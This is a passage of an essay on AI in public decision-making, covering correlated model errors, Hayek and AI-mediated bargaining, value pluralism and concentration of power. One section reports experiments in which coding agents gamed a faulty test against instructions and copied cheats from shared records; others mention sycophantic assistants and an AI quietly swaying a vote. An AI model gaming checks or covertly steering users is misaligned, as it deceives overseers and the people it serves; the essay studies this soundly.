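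A model that undervalues every old house by £25,000 is consistently wrong, and it would harm every owner of an old house. Defenders of consistency can reply that such errors are easier to find and correct than scattered ones, and one of Arbel and Hoffman's tests supports this. They hid one term in each of 119 commercial contracts and asked six models to infer it from the rest. The models were right 87% of the time. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, and all six models missed the same five.

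An audit done with a model's help found that the hidden term in each of those five contracts reversed the usual market or legal default. One licence, for example, let its holder transfer the rights to anyone without asking the owner. A court that knew this could use the models for standard deals and distrust them where the parties might have wanted something unusual. It could not have found such a pattern in the errors of six erratic readers with the same overall accuracy.

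But Arbel and Hoffman could find the errors only because they had the hidden terms. The town can likewise check its valuations if houses like those it demolishes come up for sale. Without such a check, consistency can hide a mistake. If a model undervalues two neighbours' identical houses by the same amount, the neighbours can't detect the error by comparing their payments. With inconsistent officials, they may discover a gap of £50,000 and appeal. The reply is therefore sound where there is a ground truth and someone audits against it, but much weaker where residents can only compare their treatment with one another's.

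Questions about who should pay, and who deserves compensation at all, have no such check. Cox argues that people who promise "better" decisions from machines tend to assume we already know what better is. A machine usually needs a fixed objective, and if a council is unsure what it ought to do, fixing one in advance can prevent it from considering that doubt or how much is at stake if the choice is wrong. Suppose councillors cannot decide whether tenants who lose their homes deserve as much as owners. They could adopt one rule and have a model apply it to every claim, which would make the awards coherent from the first day. Or they could decide the first few claims separately, accept that some of the awards will be inconsistent, and use what they learn from the tenants to choose the rule.

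## Whether AI makes a society better coordinated

A council could apply one consistent rule to every compensation claim and still leave residents unable to plan. They may not know when the demolition will start, whether the builder will keep to the schedule or what their neighbours intend to do. They lack order, a state in which people's plans fit together and each person can predict fairly well what others and institutions will do. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981) explains that people can pursue their ends because they know what to expect from one another.

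A society can be orderly without being coherent. Two neighbours can agree on who mows the riverbank even if one is sure the river will flood and the other is sure it won't. Consistent by-laws don't create order if everyone ignores them. Obedience is not enough either, because residents who follow every instruction from the town hall cannot plan if the instructions change each week.

Order does not require central control either. Hayek uses "organisation" for an order that someone arranges to a plan, such as a building site, and "spontaneous order" for one that forms out of people's separate actions without anyone intending it. Speakers of a language follow rules that most of them could not state, and bakers can count on flour arriving although nobody plans the town's supply of bread. Hayek compares fostering such an order to growing a crystal, where a chemist creates the right conditions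 but cannot place each molecule. Lawmakers can likewise influence the general character of a spontaneous order, but not its details. Hayek adds that a spontaneous order need not be good.

### Thirty households and a factory

AI might help a society coordinate by making it easier for many parties to bargain, by checking that they keep their agreements, and by keeping shared records of who has been reliable. The argument about bargaining goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who held that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if negotiating cost little. In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents could lower that cost enough for people to settle disputes over noise, traffic and new buildings this way.

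Suppose a factory wants to add a night shift worth £90,000 a year, and thirty nearby households have a right to quiet nights. Twenty of them would accept the noise for £1,000 a year each, nine would want £3,000, and a family with a newborn would want £12,000. These sums add up to £59,000, so a deal could leave everyone better off.

The factory and the 30 households form 465 pairs (31 × 30 / 2). Of these, 30 include the factory and 435 are pairs of households, who need to talk to each other because the noise will reach all of them or none. A mediator who deals with each party separately needs only 31 channels. In general, a hub replaces *n*(*n* − 1) links with *n*, where the first figure counts each pair twice, once in each direction (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). A residents' association could be the hub without any AI, but an AI mediator could interview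 all 30 households in one evening and bring back revised terms the next morning.

The deal can still fail with fewer talks, because each household can block the night shift and so has a reason to ask for more than its true minimum. If every household overstates its minimum by 60%, the total is £94,400 and the deal fails. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters its minimum and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that households would not benefit from overstating their minimums, because everyone receives the same price.

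A common price does not work here. It would have to be at least £12,000 to satisfy all thirty households, or £360,000 in total, which is four times what the shift is worth. Paying each household its own stated minimum costs far less but again gives households a reason to exaggerate. The club could instead accept any offer that two-thirds of its members support. The factory could then win the vote by offering each household £1,000, and the family with the newborn would get a twelfth of what it needed.

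Better software cannot remove this difficulty entirely. According to Forethought's 2026 set of proposals, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, impossibility theorems mean that parties will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator, unless they give up many good deals. Designers can only try to make such opportunities rare or hard to spot.

The parties also need to know who has which rights before they bargain. If the factory had a right to make noise, it would run the shift and pay nothing, because the households would have to offer £90,000 to stop it. The starting rights can also affect whether the shift runs at all. If it were worth only £50,000 to the factory, households with a right to quiet would refuse to sell that right, but households without it would have to raise £50,000 to stop the shift, and poor ones might not manage. Krier calls the choice of starting rights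 a constitutional one. He would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

### Keeping the agreement

A deal improves coordination only if the parties can rely on it. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that reads one side's records, answers questions both sides have agreed on, reports how complete its access was and then deletes the data. The households could learn whether the factory stayed under the noise limit without seeing its order book. If they suspected a breach, an AI arbitrator could hear both sides cheaply, with appeal to human auditors and the courts. The households could then pursue breaches that are too small to justify a lawyer's fee today.

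Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) adds software for tracking reliability. It would collect a company's public statements, separate factual claims from predictions and promises, and score each kind, so the households could check how well the factory had kept its past promises before signing. Vague promises are hard to score. Companies could also protect their ratings by saying nothing interesting or by deleting statements that had turned out to be wrong, so the software would have to track that too.

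Most of this does not yet exist in a form that a town could rely on:

| Tool | Use in the noise dispute | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Group facilitation | Collects objections and drafts terms | Working systems, including the Habermas Machine and a service called Chord |
| Negotiation by personal agents | Bargains for each party | Possible for low stakes, but not yet secure enough for high ones |
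| Arbitration | Rules on an alleged breach | Basic versions possible, but none verifiably neutral |
| Confidential auditing | Checks the noise limit | Proposal, and technically difficult |
| Reliability tracking | Shows which promises the factory kept | Early prototypes |

Negotiation by AI agents is developing quickly. A researcher interviewed in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, from the British government research agency ARIA, calls it "now surprisingly feasible", though its effects are not yet well understood. ARIA is funding work on agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf (Obadia, 2026). It also plans to test them in an open contest with prizes worth millions of pounds.

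### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Letting one powerful AI work out the best arrangement for everybody in a town, instead of bargaining, would be a form of central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against an earlier form, in which a central board would run the economy. He argued that much of the knowledge the board would need concerns particular circumstances, such as which ship has an empty hold this week or which machine stands idle. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. Statistics cannot convey it, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality.

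The people on the spot must therefore make the decisions, but they also need to fit their plans to everyone else's. Hayek argued that the price system lets them do this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of buyers use less of it without having to know why.

Krier uses this argument to support his proposal, since personal agents would leave decisions with households instead of a planner. But an agent can only bargain well if it knows what its user wants. A family may not know how much the night shift will bother them until they try to sleep through it, so a trial week could be more informative than any interview.

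Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue, in reply to Hayek, that AI makes central decisions more practical. It turns knowledge that people carried in their heads into data that can be shared, and it lets headquarters process far more data. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which stock was running low, but Walmart's head office can now see this in sales records.

They state the condition precisely in a model that could describe a café chain with two local managers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the value of that effort that a manager could realise without headquarters. In the model, central ownership is sure to produce more overall if

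λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, joint direction would have to make their effort more than 60% more productive to meet this condition. But the condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. Otherwise, local ownership does better in the model, and Hayek favoured it too. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of that knowledge AI can transfer to headquarters.

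Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives two reasons to think that much knowledge will stay with the people who have it. One is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but not put it into words. A bank manager may sense from a borrower's manner that something is wrong, but data about the meeting would contain only what somebody chose to record. This kind of argument has a poor track record. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher best known for the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example, and some cars can now drive themselves.

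The other reason is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts, or, as Zou writes in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, "prediction is not discovery". Sony's surveys, for example, found no demand for a tape player that could not record. In 1979 its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway, and people came to want one partly because it existed.

This second reason is stronger because it holds however capable the AI is. An AI planner could run experiments too, but it would then be learning by acting, as an entrepreneur does. Many firms and households trying different ideas will probably discover more than a single planner testing its own, and a failed idea will do less damage. Central planning by AI is most plausible where tasks are repetitive and well recorded, such as restocking shelves, and least plausible where people find out what they want by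 trying it.

### What happens when artificial agents join in

Easy communication may not be enough to produce order, even among AI agents. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent in a group one good and made it want another. Barter worked in the smallest groups, but with eight to twelve agents it succeeded less than half the time. A central planner helped only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs did not lead them to invent money. Once the researchers added an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted. The planner's failure only weakly supports Hayek's case against central planning, since an ordinary program with a full list of goods and wants could have solved the problem at once. But the agents did better with an institution that somebody had designed for them.

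Simple programs have sometimes helped groups of people coordinate. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed people in networks of twenty. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their immediate neighbours' choices. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour.

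Groups often got stuck when every player had made the best choice available locally but a clash remained somewhere. To get unstuck, somebody had to make a choice that looked worse. The researchers replaced three players in some groups with bots that usually avoided clashes, and varied how often the bots chose at random instead. When the bots had the most connections and chose at random 10% of the time, groups solved 85% of games, compared with 67% for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots that never chose at random brought no significant improvement, and neither did bots that chose at random 30% of the time.

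Only one of nine combinations of randomness and position clearly helped, which can happen by chance. However, bots of this kind worked about as well in a further experiment where players knew about them. They also changed how people played with one another, which reduced clashes in parts of the network that the bots did not touch. The players all wanted the same outcome, unlike a factory and its neighbours. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) used bots that influenced who was connected to whom in a game where people could gain by letting others pay for a shared benefit. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

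AI agents can also spread bad behaviour to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that honest code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated.

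Cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating attempts, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

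All the tasks involved programming, no people took part, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But the results point to a risk in shared records of reliability. If a faulty audit passes a factory that runs its loudest machines only when the meter is off, other factories' agents could learn the trick from the record, which was meant to discourage cheating.

### Coordination against outsiders

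A group can coordinate well at other people's expense. Suppose three builders could each construct the town's flood barrier for £4 million, and competition would keep their bids close to that. If their agents agree that one firm will bid £5 million and the others more, the town pays about £1 million extra. Such cartels often break down because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. The tools that make the noise agreement dependable would also make the cartel dependable, because a confidential auditor could catch the undercutting and a record of past reliability would help the builders choose partners who keep their word.

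Forethought lists price-setting, crime rings and coup plots among the possible misuses of these tools. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to coordinate against such groups. It also considers open facilitation safer than confidential tools. These arguments are based on how the tools would work, as nobody has yet measured their effect on collusion.

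People can collude without bad intentions. The factory and the thirty households might agree to send the night lorries through the next village. All 31 parties would gain, so the deal would count as a success if the mediator served only them. To prevent this, someone would have to require the mediator to look for people a deal would harm and include them in the negotiations.

### Many institutions, one model

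Order also becomes fragile if many institutions rely on the same AI model, because the correlated errors that weaken a single group's vote can then affect every institution at once. Suppose twenty towns along a river use AI flood warnings, and the region has pumps and crews to help at most five unprepared towns. If each town uses a different model that misses one flood in ten, and the models' errors are independent, an average of two towns get no warning of a given flood. More than five get no warning about 1.1% of the time.

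Now suppose all twenty towns switch to the same better model, which misses one flood in twenty. The switch is sensible for each town, and the average number of unprepared towns falls from two to one. But the towns now all miss the same floods, so the region is overwhelmed in 5% of floods, more than four times as often as before.

Buying from different companies may not prevent this. Krier expects a wide variety of specialised agents, but grants that many may descend from "a few common foundational ancestors", so products with different names could share a fault. Choosing one trustworthy model for everybody is also risky, because a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude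 model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

Hayek thought that a fully organised society would be "altogether dependent on one mind". Towns that all use one model could end up in a similar position without anyone planning it. A regional authority could require some of them to use a different model, or to employ people who read the river gauges and can issue a warning themselves. Those towns would probably make more mistakes in ordinary years, so the others might have to compensate them.

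## The objection from value pluralism

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. A model used to decide what a town should protect from floods may therefore have no complete ranking to learn, even if only one town uses it. Using the same model in many towns adds a less basic problem. The towns would all have the same priorities, just as towns that rely on one flood model all miss the same floods, but no flood would ever show them that their priorities were wrong.

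Suppose the riverside town needs a hospital that will stay dry in a flood, and the only high ground nearby is a hill with a grove. Some families have buried their dead there for centuries and consider the trees sacred. The council can build on the hill or leave it alone.

### What pluralists claim

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin is the best-known pluralist. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he recalled that nearly all the thinkers he read as a student assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers fit together into a single whole. Machiavelli made him doubt the third assumption. Christian humility and the boldness that built the Roman republic are both admirable, but a state cannot be founded on both, and Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between them. Berlin concluded,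 in a passage quoted on the blog Philocrites, that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together".

Berlin's pluralism differs from relativism because he thought that values were objective and that people could understand values they did not share. A resident who would build the hospital can see why the grove matters to the families, but she could not understand someone who worshipped the trees only because they were made of wood. A relativist thinks values are like a preference for coffee or champagne, where there is nothing more to discuss once each person has stated a preference.

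Pluralism is more than the observation that people disagree. Two councillors who differ over how many lives the hospital would save disagree about a fact, and one of them may be mistaken. But the conflict between the hospital and the grove can remain even when everyone accepts the same facts, and it can arise within one person, such as a nurse whose grandparents are buried on the hill.

John Rawls made a different claim, which he called reasonable pluralism. In a free society, people who reason carefully and in good faith will continue to hold different religious and moral views, partly because their experiences lead them to weigh complex evidence differently. Because this claim is about people, it could be true even if one ranking of values were correct, and Berlin's could be true in a town where everybody agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that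 a defence of toleration need not assume that there are many moral values. An AI that somehow found the correct ranking would refute Berlin, but Rawls could still object that the families had reasonable grounds to reject it.

### Putting the grove and the hospital on one scale

The objection assumes that some values conflict and have no common scale, and that an AI system that scores outcomes or seeks consensus must impose one. If both assumptions are true, the system's decisions lose something even when most people approve of them.

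One argument for the first premise relies on a small improvement to one option. Suppose a resident has thought hard and judges neither the grove nor the hospital better. If she scored them equally, adding one hospital bed would raise the hospital's score and she would then prefer it. But many people in her position would remain torn, which implies that they are not ranking the options by any single score. A sceptic can reply that the resident is merely unsure which option scores higher, and that one bed is too little to remove her doubt.

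Regret also supports the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. Such regret would be odd if they had simply chosen more of a single good over less of it. But someone who measures everything in well-being could still regret that the families bore the loss while others got the benefit. Pluralists also disagree about whether having several values makes some of them impossible to compare. The premise is therefore plausible but unproven.

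The second premise is easiest to defend for systems that score outcomes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks any two outcomes, which is just what pluralists say cannot always be done. A more careful system could score each value separately, as in this invented example:

| Plan | Health | Grove |
|---|---|---|
| Full hospital on the hill | 9 | 0 |
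| No hospital, grove untouched | 3 | 10 |
| Smaller hospital, half the grove kept | 6 | 4 |
| The same, with a road through the trees | 5 | 3 |

The system can reject the fourth plan without comparing health with the grove, because the third is better on both. To choose among the other three, it needs a way to trade health against the grove. If health has weight *w* and the grove 1 − *w*, the full hospital wins when *w* is above 0.625 and the untouched grove wins when it is below. The compromise never wins, although a council might sensibly choose it. A rule that maximised the lower of each plan's two scores would pick the compromise, but it also assumes that a 4 for the grove can be compared with a 6 for health. *The Specification Trap* accepts that separate scores are an improvement, but argues that they only postpone the problem. Replacing the numbers with written principles does not avoid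 it either, since someone still has to decide which principle takes priority on the hill.

Systems that seek consensus do not need such a scale, because residents can rank statements without giving reasons. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues instead that the designers of the Habermas Machine treated convergence as evidence of success, and so decided, before anyone took part, that democracy aims at consensus. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but such a mediator can also draft a statement that describes a disagreement, and the Habermas Machine's wording gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. The second premise is therefore true of scoring systems and only partly true of mediators.

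Even where both premises hold, the objection counts against AI only if people deciding without it would have avoided the loss. If councillors vote by a show of hands to build on the hill, the grove is still lost.

### Why facts fit together and values may not

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that true statements form a connected web that lies do not fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, asks whether this applies to values as well as facts.

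Truths are systematic, in his sense, if they are consistent and support one another, so that some follow from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains one cross. Someone notes that it is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column, the right-hand column or the right-hand square of the middle row. If the note about the right-hand column goes missing, a reader can recover it from the others, because the cross must be in the middle row and is not in that row's right-hand square.

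The same connections help to expose falsehoods. A detective can reject a false story that several witnesses agree on if it conflicts with something he knows for certain. An AI trained on incomplete and partly false text could in principle use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors, although Queloz thinks current training makes only limited use of them.

If pluralists are right, values offer much less help of this kind. When two records of the river's height conflict, at least one is wrong, and both are in doubt until someone finds the error. But "the town ought to build the hospital" and "the town ought to spare the grove" can conflict without either being wrong. The council has to judge which matters more. It will still regret overruling the other claim, and may apologise to the families or compensate them. A system that treated the conflict as an error and deleted one side would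 represent the town's values less accurately. It also could not work out the grove's importance from the town's other values, the way the reader worked out the missing note.

This argument suggests that models need more examples to learn about values than about facts, but they may still be able to learn. Language models use irregular verbs correctly, even though these verbs follow no general rule, because they appear so often in the training data. Models should have the most difficulty where there are few precedents, as with the grove, but people have no system to guide them there either.

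Queloz's second argument is about who has to make the decision. Even if an adviser knew everything a councillor had ever cared about and told her that, all things considered, she should build the hospital, she would still have to decide whether to vote for it. Queloz draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Tossing a coin would be the wrong response, because there are reasons on each side. The person choosing has to settle which reasons matter most to her, and may learn something about herself by doing so. In such cases, Queloz writes, the point may be that the decision is ours, even if it is not objectively the best one.

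Queloz argues that the councillor could not avoid this by resolving always to follow the AI, because she would still have to decide when and how to carry out its advice. This reply is weak because she could ask the AI about that as well. Queloz also accepts that each person would have to answer for themselves even if all values fitted together, so pluralism adds to this argument but is not its basis.

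The argument is also weaker for a council than for one person, because the families with graves on the hill are already subject to a decision made by someone else. Someone who answers to the town should still adopt the decision and be able to explain why the hospital mattered more, but they can do both while taking a great deal of advice from AI.

### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* by thinking about societies. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one is Krier, who proposed letting AI agents bargain over noise and traffic. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people would end up with the same beliefs, values and plans if they had enough time, information and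 reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion.

Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that better reasoning would bring people into agreement with the axiom about parallel lines in geometry. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got different but consistent geometries, and Leibo and colleagues want to see what follows if theorists of AI drop the assumption of convergence. Disagreement then no longer looks like a mistake. On this view, practical arrangements such as traffic laws, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. Drivers with different destinations can share a road, and a family can accept a planning decision it hates because it regards the procedure as valid.

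On this view, the council could ask an AI for terms that the families and the future patients can live with, such as moving the graves with the proper rites or giving the families a say in what happens to the remaining trees. It should not ask the AI to discover what the town really values.

Leibo and colleagues point out that deep disagreements have persisted despite more education, more information and more time to think. That is good evidence about actual societies, but it cannot show what would happen under ideal conditions that no society has reached. They present rejecting convergence as a choice of starting point, so they do not need to show that people would still disagree under those conditions.

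They decline to assume that people will converge even on questions of fact, because standards of evidence also differ between cultures. This goes further than the objection requires. A council can hardly plan for floods on that basis, since its standards of evidence don't affect whether the river rises. They still separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible values, and a pluralist needs only that distinction.

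Leibo and colleagues reply to the charge of relativism that people can study methods of managing conflict rigorously even if norms differ from place to place. Berlin would have answered differently, since he thought the values themselves were objective. The difference matters for the families on the hill because a town can be stable while treating them badly. Leibo and colleagues grant that stability can come from coercion, self-interest or inertia as well as from a procedure people respect. The town's residents therefore need some standard besides stability to recognise the bad treatment.

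### Whether AI narrows the range of views

A council can weigh a value only if somebody raises it. Language models could make some values less likely to be raised if the models' answers cover a smaller range of views than people's do.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five AI agents with people on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The study tested 11 set-ups, using models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each of 1,980 runs, the agents rated a list of considerations and ranked several policies twice, and in two-thirds of the runs they held a discussion in between. For the human side of the comparison, 407 assembly members had answered the same surveys.

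To measure diversity, he treated each member's answers as a point in space and averaged the distances between members. Members of the human groups started 18.8 apart on average and moved closer, to 17.6. Members of the AI groups started only about 6.5 apart and moved slightly further apart when they talked.

He also measured whether discussion helped members connect their reasons to their conclusions. For each pair of members, he calculated how closely their ratings of the considerations matched (*c*) and how closely their policy rankings matched (*p*), both as correlations. The index for the group is

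1 − 2 × the average of |*c* − *p*|.

Two members who disagree as strongly about the considerations as about the policies score 1, while two with *c* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.2 score 0.2. The index therefore does not reward agreement for its own sake, which a pluralist should welcome. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies but by only 0.029 in AI groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on contested ones such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. They scored about as well as people on respect and the quality of justification, so an official who read only the transcripts would not have noticed their smaller gain on the index.

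Part of the gap in diversity comes from the design. Most groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions and no deliberate randomness, so their members were bound to start out alike. But even in groups that mixed models from different companies, members started only about 9.5 apart.

There is also evidence that models can express a much wider range of views. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real people's answers, and they then started 27.7 apart, further than people did. Their index did not improve, though. They mainly changed their views of the considerations and kept their preferred policies, whereas people's policy preferences had moved more. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is weak evidence on whether better personas would help.

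The AI groups included no people, so these results do not show what happens to a council that uses AI. Flechtner cites more direct evidence from Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), who report that people's writing becomes more uniform when they use a language model. On the platform Habermolt, AI representatives that had not interviewed their users about a topic also wrote more similar opinions.

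Other uses of language models could widen the range of considerations. Queloz thinks these models are already much better than people at listing potentially relevant considerations. He describes Kaleido, a model that generates a hundred considerations for a situation, removes the irrelevant and repeated ones, and labels the rest as supporting or opposing the action. A councillor who had thought of the grove only as land might learn from such a list that it is also a burial ground and a place of worship. The risk of narrowing therefore looks greater when a model is used to represent residents' views than when it is used to prompt their thinking.

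An assistant can also weaken debate without making residents' opinions more alike. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that assistants learn to agree with whoever is using them. If one resident hears from an assistant that the hospital obviously comes first, and her neighbour hears that the grove does, the town's opinions stay varied, but each resident arrives at the meeting less prepared for the other's reasons.

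### Systems that report disagreement

If the trouble is that a system returns one answer, designers can build systems that return several. KITA AI, which researchers in Macau, Singapore and South Africa built for policymakers, is a recent example. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a sequence of modules, which would handle the hill roughly as follows:

1. A language model proposes who has a stake, such as patients, nurses, worshippers and taxpayers, and gives each an AI agent with its own values. Users can also choose the stakeholders themselves.
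2. The agents make proposals and challenge one another under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it.
3. The system works out which proposals survive. If the agents do not converge, it reports this as a result, with the reasons for each position.
4. Separate reports assess the proposals under different value systems, including several philosophical traditions and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

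This meets much of the objection. The council would see a conflict that a single score would have hidden, and it would still have to choose. Whether councils would choose better is unknown. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues built a way to compare KITA AI's proposals with the outcomes of past debates, but they report no accuracy figures and no trial with officials. They also warn that its output is no substitute for consulting the population, because the agents carry the biases of the underlying models. Later steps cannot recover a stakeholder that the first step misses.

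The rules of debate can put some values at a disadvantage. A worshipper may believe it is wrong to haggle over a sacred place, and may refuse to say how many beds the grove is worth. Under these rules, an agent that imitated her faithfully would also refuse, and so concede the point. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls the general problem ontological flattening. AI systems define what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence, and people may be able to contest a system's output but not those definitions. If the grove enters the analysis as half a hectare of woodland with heritage value, the families have lost much of their case before the debate begins.

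Town planners reduced things to categories long before AI, so this is more a reason to take care over the inputs than to avoid the technology. The families could describe the grove in their own words, and the report could include that description unchanged next to any score.

### Models for different communities

Leibo and colleagues prefer variety between systems. They propose that communities shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society, and that users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over it. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests something similar for individuals, with many AIs that each follow a more coherent version of one person's morality. Berlin would doubt that even one person's values can always be made coherent.

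Adjustable models work well where each group can make its own choice. Once the hospital is open, an assistant for Jewish patients and one for Hindu patients could give different advice about food or mourning. But adjustable models don't settle the dispute over the hill, because the families' model would recommend keeping the grove, the patients' model would recommend building, and the council can do only one. A list that represents opinions in proportion has the same limit, since it can include both views but the council cannot carry out both.

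Someone also has to decide what a community's norms are. If the elders configure the families' model, the AI meant to represent the community will work against a granddaughter who would rather have the hospital. Designers could let members adjust their own versions, but then no single version would represent the community.

### What majorities already do

The strongest reply is that ordinary democracy also overrides minorities. If seven of twelve councillors vote for the hospital, the families lose the grove even if no AI is involved. No voting rule avoids this kind of loss, and the impossibility theorems apply to people and machines alike. Public bodies also already use common scales, as when a health service compares treatments by their cost per year of healthy life, and an AI may just replace a crude scale with a better one.

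The reply refutes any claim that AI introduces the sacrifice of values into politics, but a vote still differs from a score in ways that matter to a pluralist. A seven-to-five vote puts the disagreement on record, and the five can keep arguing or try to win the next election. The vote also settles only that case. A council that builds on this hill has not agreed on how many beds are worth a grave, and it can spare the next grove without contradicting itself.

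A model with fixed weights applies the same rate everywhere. Suppose twenty towns face the choice in the table. If each council decides for itself, some will probably build the hospital and others will keep their groves, so both values survive somewhere in the region. If all twenty follow the same model, every town loses its grove when health has a weight of 0.65, and no town gets a hospital when the weight is 0.6. Every town might approve either policy, but the region would still lose something that twenty separate decisions would probably have kept. This is the clearest case of a loss caused by the AI, and it depends on the fixed weights and the number of towns that share them.

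The objection therefore counts against using a score to settle such choices, and much less against using AI to prepare them. It does not apply to the flood forecast or the estimate of how many lives the hospital would save. For the choice itself, the council could use the model to find that the full hospital ranks first only if health gets more than 62.5% of the weight, and that the compromise does not rank first under any weighting of these scores. Councillors could then argue about whether health deserves that much weight here, and whether they want the compromise anyway. If they decide to build, they can record what the town gave up and what it owes the families in return.

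## The objection from concentration of power

The councillors can argue about the 62.5% only if somebody shows them the weights. Suppose a supplier sets the weights and shows the council only the final ranking. If health is weighted at 0.62, the untouched grove ranks first, and at 0.63 the full hospital does. The supplier would then have chosen between the grove and the hospital, while the town believed it had made the choice itself.

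Critics argue from cases like this that AI advice can shift power to a few people. Those who train, instruct or host an AI system can influence every decision that relies on it, and the people affected can rarely see them do it. Critics also argue that a model is much harder to hold accountable than an official, whom voters can dismiss and lawyers can question.

The problem remains even when the advice is accurate. A council has more reason to follow an adviser that is right 99% of the time than a poor one, so controlling the better adviser gives more influence over the council's decisions. Accurate advice can also be one-sided. A model could list every true drawback of charging the flood plain and omit the drawbacks of a flat charge.

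### Five places to tilt a consultation

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | A small change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Council officers | Vote on the options for the dam in a different order | Any of the three options can win |
| Model | Developer | The assistant persuades one opponent in thirty | A referendum goes the other way |
| Instructions | Supplier or officers | Raise the weight of health from 0.62 to 0.63 | The hospital replaces the grove |
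| Summary | Officers or a contractor | Misfile 22 of 4,000 responses | Councillors never see a complaint |
| Access | Supplier or a government | Withdraw the best model from one side | That side argues less well |

The dam shows how much the question matters, because the larger council's majorities formed a cycle: rebuilding beat repair, repair beat removal, and removal beat rebuilding. If the clerk puts repair against removal first, and then the winner against rebuilding, the council rebuilds the dam. Starting with rebuilding against repair leads to removal, and starting with removal against rebuilding leads to repair. The clerk can choose the outcome without misleading anybody, and so could whoever controls an AI that drafts the agenda.

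Suppose 10,000 residents are about to vote on the flat charge. At first, 4,900 favour it and 5,100 oppose it, and 60% of each side ask the same assistant about it before voting. If the assistant persuades one in thirty of the 3,060 opponents who use it, and nobody switches the other way, the charge passes by 5,002 votes to 4,998. If 200 towns hold such a vote, with initial support ranging evenly from 40% to 60%, a shift of one percentage point changes the result in about ten of them.

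Suppose officers report every theme that at least 200 of the 4,000 responses raise, and 220 residents ask for compensation for tenants. If the tool files 22 of these under "general comments", the theme falls to 198 and disappears from the report. Every summary leaves something out, but this omission could serve somebody's interests. An inspector who checks 100 responses at random has about a 57% chance of finding none of the 22.

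Officials have always controlled the questions and summaries, and some have abused that control. With AI, one developer can control them in hundreds of towns at once.

### Why the usual checks may fail

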